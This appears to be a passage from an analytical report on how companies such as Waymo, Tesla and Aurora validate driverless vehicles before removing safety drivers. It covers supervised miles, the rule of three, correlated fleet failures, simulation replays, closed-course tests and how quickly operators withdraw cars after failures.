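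Tesla moved the safety monitor to the driver's seat only for highway trips, which fits a concern about higher speeds better than a response to regulation. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggests that the timing may have had more to do with regulation. That is possible, but a rule about driverless cars in general would have given Tesla a reason to move the monitor on every trip.

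Tesla then began removing the monitors. It tested cars with nobody aboard in late 2025, and in January 2026 it started carrying customers in Austin without a monitor. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla had told regulators of eight crashes in six months of 2025, when employees were still in the cars. Without the mileage or the causes, it is hard to judge from that number whether the cars were ready. Investors still welcomed the change, and Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% the day those rides began. A company can therefore benefit from removing monitors whether or not it has good evidence that its cars are ready.

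The change apparently took about seven months to reach the whole Austin fleet. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that it seemed complete. The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website whose founder had described its data to The Verge, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026).

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Even if "notable" covers everything that matters, a fleet that averaged one such incident every 127,000 miles would have about a 5% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed a million miles by 3 September. Waymo's fleet drives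 slightly more than that in two days.

It is unknown whether any of those miles were on highways. If none were, Tesla removed the supervisor on city streets first and left highways for later, as Waymo did. If some were, Tesla may have gone from its first highway rides with a monitor to highway rides without one in less than a year.

### The changes compared

Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and Baidu also run robotaxis, so their new vehicles and highway services would be closer comparisons than Aurora's trucks. The table marks them as not researched, so they may have published information that this report doesn't cover.

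| Operator | Change | Supervision used | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | New routes | Yes, for about six weeks between Dallas and Laredo | Validating each route |
| Aurora | Night driving | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aurora | Rain, fog and heavy wind | Unknown; driverless trucks pulled over until approved | Weather not yet validated |
| Aurora | International truck with new hardware | Almost certainly, in road tests; mileage unknown | Closing the safety case |
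| Aurora and Volvo | Same hardware in a Volvo truck | Yes, with driverless operation planned for early 2027 | Validating Volvo's firmware |
| Aurora and PACCAR | None; an observer moved to the driver's seat | No, according to Aurora | PACCAR's request over prototype parts |
| Kodiak | From private roads to highways | Unknown | Separate safety case |
| Tesla, before it was driverless | Highways | Yes, from the driver's seat instead of the passenger seat | The trip included a highway |
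| Tesla, since January 2026 | Highways without a monitor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zoox, Pony.ai and Baidu | New vehicles or highways | Not researched | Not researched |

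## What supervised miles and employee rides can detect

The case for bringing back specialists assumes that the company will find dangerous faults before it removes the specialists again. Waymo ran supervised freeway tests for years and driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix for about 22 months. Five months after the public launch, its cars began driving into closed lanes. The trials may have missed the fault, or a later software release may have introduced it, in which case they could not have found it.

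### The rule of three

Suppose a company drives N miles without a failure. If failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λN). That chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier estimates for Waymo's snow miles and Tesla's unsupervised miles rely on it.

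By this rule, a million miles without a failure rule out a failure rate worse than about one every 333,000 miles. They don't rule out a rate of one every 2 million miles, because a system that fails that often has about a 61% chance of completing a million test miles without a failure.

| Average distance between failures | Chance that a million miles show none | Clean miles needed to rule out a worse rate |
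|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.005% | 300,000 |
| 500,000 miles | 14% | 1.5 million |
| 1 million miles | 37% | 3 million |
| 2 million miles | 61% | 6 million |
| 10 million miles | 90% | 30 million |

A million-mile trial will almost certainly expose a failure that happens every 100,000 miles, so supervised driving is a good way to find common faults. Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo estimates on its safety page that human drivers on ordinary streets in its cities have 3.91 crashes with an injury per million miles, but only 0.23 with a serious or fatal injury. A robotaxi company with no such crashes would need about 770,000 miles to show that it beats the first rate and 13 million to show that it beats the second. One serious crash would raise the 13 million to about 21 million.

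Waymo rightly points out that a large difference from human drivers takes fewer miles to establish than a small one. That helps when measuring the total crash rate of a big fleet, but not much when looking for one rare hazard in a small trial.

### How many freeway miles Waymo drove

The Phoenix trial lasted more than four times as long as the 150 days between the public launch and the first closed-lane entry that Waymo listed. Miles would be a better measure than days, but Waymo has published very little freeway mileage data. At the launch, it reported "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests, and it has given no freeway total for the public service.

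Waymo's safety page, the source of its best-known safety figures, counts 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It compares crash rates only on ordinary streets because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too limited, although the public had been riding on freeways for more than four months by then. Waymo could still have had enough evidence to launch, since a comparison with human crash rates takes more miles than a decision that also draws on simulation.

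The public service may have covered more freeway miles in five months than the trial did in 22. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week on all roads. If a tenth of those were on freeways, the cars would have driven about 8.6 million freeway miles before the first listed entry. A fault that appears on average once in that distance would have about a 70% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3 million miles.

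The failures in April are therefore weak evidence that Waymo ran its trial carelessly. A better criticism is that "millions of miles" could mean 2 million or 9 million, and the trial could have detected much rarer failures over 9 million miles than over 2 million.

### Cars that fail together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and Waymo's were not. Its July filing with NHTSA lists 13 entries into closures, all on three of the 188 days between the public launch and the May halt. Two of those days had five or more entries each. If cars had entered closures independently at the same average rate, the chance of even one such day in that period would have been about one in 400,000.

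The likely reason is that the cars share software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of distinct closures, so the seven cars in May may have met one confusing stretch of road or several.

This makes a clean record less valuable than its mileage suggests. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million freeway miles and passes a closed lane every 2,000 miles, as in the earlier invented example. It makes 5,000 passes. If it meets only 100 different closures, 50 cars pass each one. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent tests that the passes are worth:

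effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of passes, m is the number of cars per closure, and ρ measures how closely the results of cars at the same closure agree. It is 0 if one car's result doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the cars at each closure all succeed or all fail.

| Agreement between cars (ρ) | Independent tests in 5,000 passes | Failure rate that clean passes can't rule out |
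|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | about 850 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

In the last row, the fleet could have a perfect record over 10 million miles and still fail at one new closure in 33. If road crews set up 50 new closures a week, the fleet might fail at one or two of them, and several cars could drive into each.

The same arithmetic is a reason to use a small test crew rather than a large fleet. If all the cars would succeed or fail at the same closures, one supervised car that handles 1,000 different closures correctly provides as much evidence as 50 cars that each handle the same 1,000. A company preparing for freeways should therefore set its specialists a target for the number of different closures, merges and breakdowns they encounter, and treat mileage as secondary.

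### What a takeover hides

A specialist protects people near the car and also catches mistakes that the system may not flag. If she brakes for cones that the software hasn't recognised, engineers can use the time and place of her takeover to investigate.

But the safety driver's skill also makes the system's crash record look better than it is. If she prevents nine in ten failures from becoming crashes, a million crash-free supervised miles provide only about as much evidence about driverless crashes as 100,000 crash-free driverless miles. The company therefore replays takeovers in simulation to estimate how many crashes would have happened without her.

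The engineers start from the recording of the seconds before the takeover, leave the software in control and calculate where the car would have gone. After the takeover, the recording is no longer reliable, because the real car braked and its cameras photographed the cones from positions that the simulated car never reaches.

For closed lanes, the missing camera views are a bigger problem than the uncertain reactions of other drivers. A simulator can generate new images, or it can skip perception and give the software a list of the objects around the car. The second method is simpler, but if the car failed to recognise cones, a perfect list of cones removes that fault from the test. The simulated car will then stop, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the specialist intervened too soon.

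A few such errors can change the result. For example, specialists might take over 40 times near closures, and replays might show that the car would have crossed the cones in 3 of those cases. If the replays miss a failure in just 3 of the other 37, the true number of failures is 6 instead of 3.

### Whether specialists stay alert

The system becomes harder to supervise as it improves. If a specialist covers 100 miles in a shift and the system needs her to intervene once every 20,000 miles, she will wait about 200 shifts for her first intervention. In the earlier example of a closed lane at 65 miles per hour, she could watch for about three seconds and still stop in time, so if she glanced away for slightly longer than that, she could not.

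Even a specialist who watches the road may not act. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a closed track for their 2018 paper, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After drivers had supervised a highly reliable system for about half an hour, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Neither instructions about the system's limits nor reminders to supervise it prevented this.

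The experiment is well designed because the drivers had time to build trust and faced a physical obstacle without warning. Waymo's specialists would probably do better, since they are trained for the work and know they are testing an unfinished system. Still, the experiment is uncomfortably similar to approaching a closed freeway lane, where a specialist may see the cones in plenty of time and wait because the car has always slowed down before.

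A specialist's lapse in attention harms safety more than it harms the evidence, because the car records its surroundings whether or not the specialist notices them. Engineers can later search the recordings for cars that crossed a line of cones, using recognition software that is more accurate but too slow to run in a moving car.

### What employees notice, and when they ride

Nobody takes over on an employee's driverless trip, so the company sees what the system does after a mistake. For example, it learns whether the car finds its way out of a closed lane or stops among the workers.

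Passengers can also report what they see during a ride. When Waymo announced the Phoenix trips, it expected employees to provide "invaluable feedback about the service and rider experience". A passenger who sees a road crew beside the window can report that the car is in the wrong place even if the system has detected nothing, but nobody is there to do so when the car drives empty between trips.

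But employees may not ride when and where the public does. Waymo's staff started riding outside rush hour, and a company's employees may use the cars mostly to commute. Road agencies often close freeway lanes at night or at weekends to avoid the heaviest traffic. The Phoenix entries, on 11 and 19 April 2026, happened on a Saturday and a Sunday.

Suppose 20% of the public's freeway trips are at weekends but only 2% of employees' trips are. A trial of 100,000 employee trips would then include 2,000 weekend trips, the same number as 10,000 public trips would. Waymo hasn't published when its employees rode, so a shortage of weekend trips is only a possible reason the trial didn't expose the fault. It can't be the whole explanation, since the seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes on a Monday.

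A company can easily correct much of this bias by asking staff to ride at the hours and on the routes that customers will use, or by sending out empty cars to fill the gaps. Differences in attitude are harder to remove. People who work on the cars may forgive an odd manoeuvre that would alarm a customer, though they may also spot a fault that a customer would miss.

### Simulation and the hazards nobody listed

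Most road miles are uneventful, so driving them is an inefficient way to study rare events. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a paper on a public Waymo driving dataset, describes an automated search of 6.39 million logged miles for rare and challenging scenarios. About 0.1% of the miles (6,888) met the criteria, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the search found. At those rates, a million test miles would yield about 320 miles of useful rare events.

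Simulation lets engineers reuse those events and combine them. A list of 20 hazards gives 190 pairs. If each hazard has 50 versions, each pair has 2,500 combinations, which makes 475,000 tests in all, more than any fleet could arrange on real roads. Such testing might have exposed the fault behind the May entries, if Waymo's software gave another freeway hazard priority over the closure.

But engineers have to write the list of hazards, and if they leave out a rolling line of patrol cars holding back traffic, none of the 475,000 tests will include one. More computing power doesn't help, because it only adds versions of the hazards they have already thought of.

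Real crashes are a good source of hazards that engineers didn't invent. Waymo reports on its safety page that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is strong evidence about the dangers of human driving, such as speeding and distraction, but weaker evidence about mistakes peculiar to software. A car that treats a gap between cones as an escape route may be making an error that hardly ever appears in records of fatal crashes involving human drivers.

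Simulation can therefore replace many road miles in tests of known hazards and their combinations, provided that the software has to recognise realistic objects itself. It is poor at revealing hazards that nobody has recorded or imagined. To find those, a company needs cars on varied roads, and it is much safer to have specialists in them.

### Closed-course tests

A closed course avoids the problem of unrealistic images, because the cones, lights, tyres and sensors are real. Engineers can also test situations there that would be reckless to stage near a real road crew, such as a truck drifting towards the car beside a closed lane. Waymo (2023) was testing collision avoidance on a closed track more than two years before it let the public ride on freeways.

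The main limitation is the number of different layouts tested. A team that builds 60 layouts and drives through each one ten times gets 600 results. If the car behaves the same way every time it meets a given layout, those results count as only 60 independent tests, and a perfect score is still consistent with a 5% failure rate on new layouts.

The team could make the layouts more realistic by copying road agencies' plans for closures. But crews don't always put the cones where the plan shows them, and a lorry can knock some over. A supervised car on a real freeway will encounter misplaced and fallen cones without anyone having to think of them in advance.

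### Staged growth and fast withdrawal

The remaining replies are ways to limit the damage from faults that testing will miss. Expanding the service in stages puts fewer people at risk from a common fault, but it also means a rare one takes longer to find, because it may not appear until the service is large.

When cars tend to fail together, a limit on total mileage isn't enough. Five cars can enter the same closure in one evening without adding noticeably to the fleet's miles. It would be more useful to limit how many cars may approach a new closure before one has passed it safely. For planned roadworks, the company could send a supervised car through first, but would have to repeat the check whenever the crew moved the cones.

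Quickly withdrawing the cars from freeways is a sensible safeguard, because they can still serve passengers on ordinary streets. How well it works depends on how soon the company notices a failure and treats it as a warning about the whole fleet. A car that doesn't recognise a closure can't automatically alert the others. If a car reaches the closure every 20 minutes and the company takes two hours to react, about six more cars will arrive in that time.

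Waymo's record on this is mixed. It restricted freeway driving the day after the May entries. In April, however, its safety committee did not begin its review until nine days after the first entry, and by then five more cars had made the same kind of mistake. In the autumn, Waymo continued public freeway rides for more than five weeks after the first entry and suspended them only after California's ban.

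Each further entry adds to the chance of harm. If each had an independent 1% chance of injuring someone, 13 entries would carry a risk of about 12%. Withdrawing after the first would have kept the risk at 1%, but even an immediate withdrawal can't prevent the first failure from hurting a road worker, whereas an attentive specialist sometimes can.
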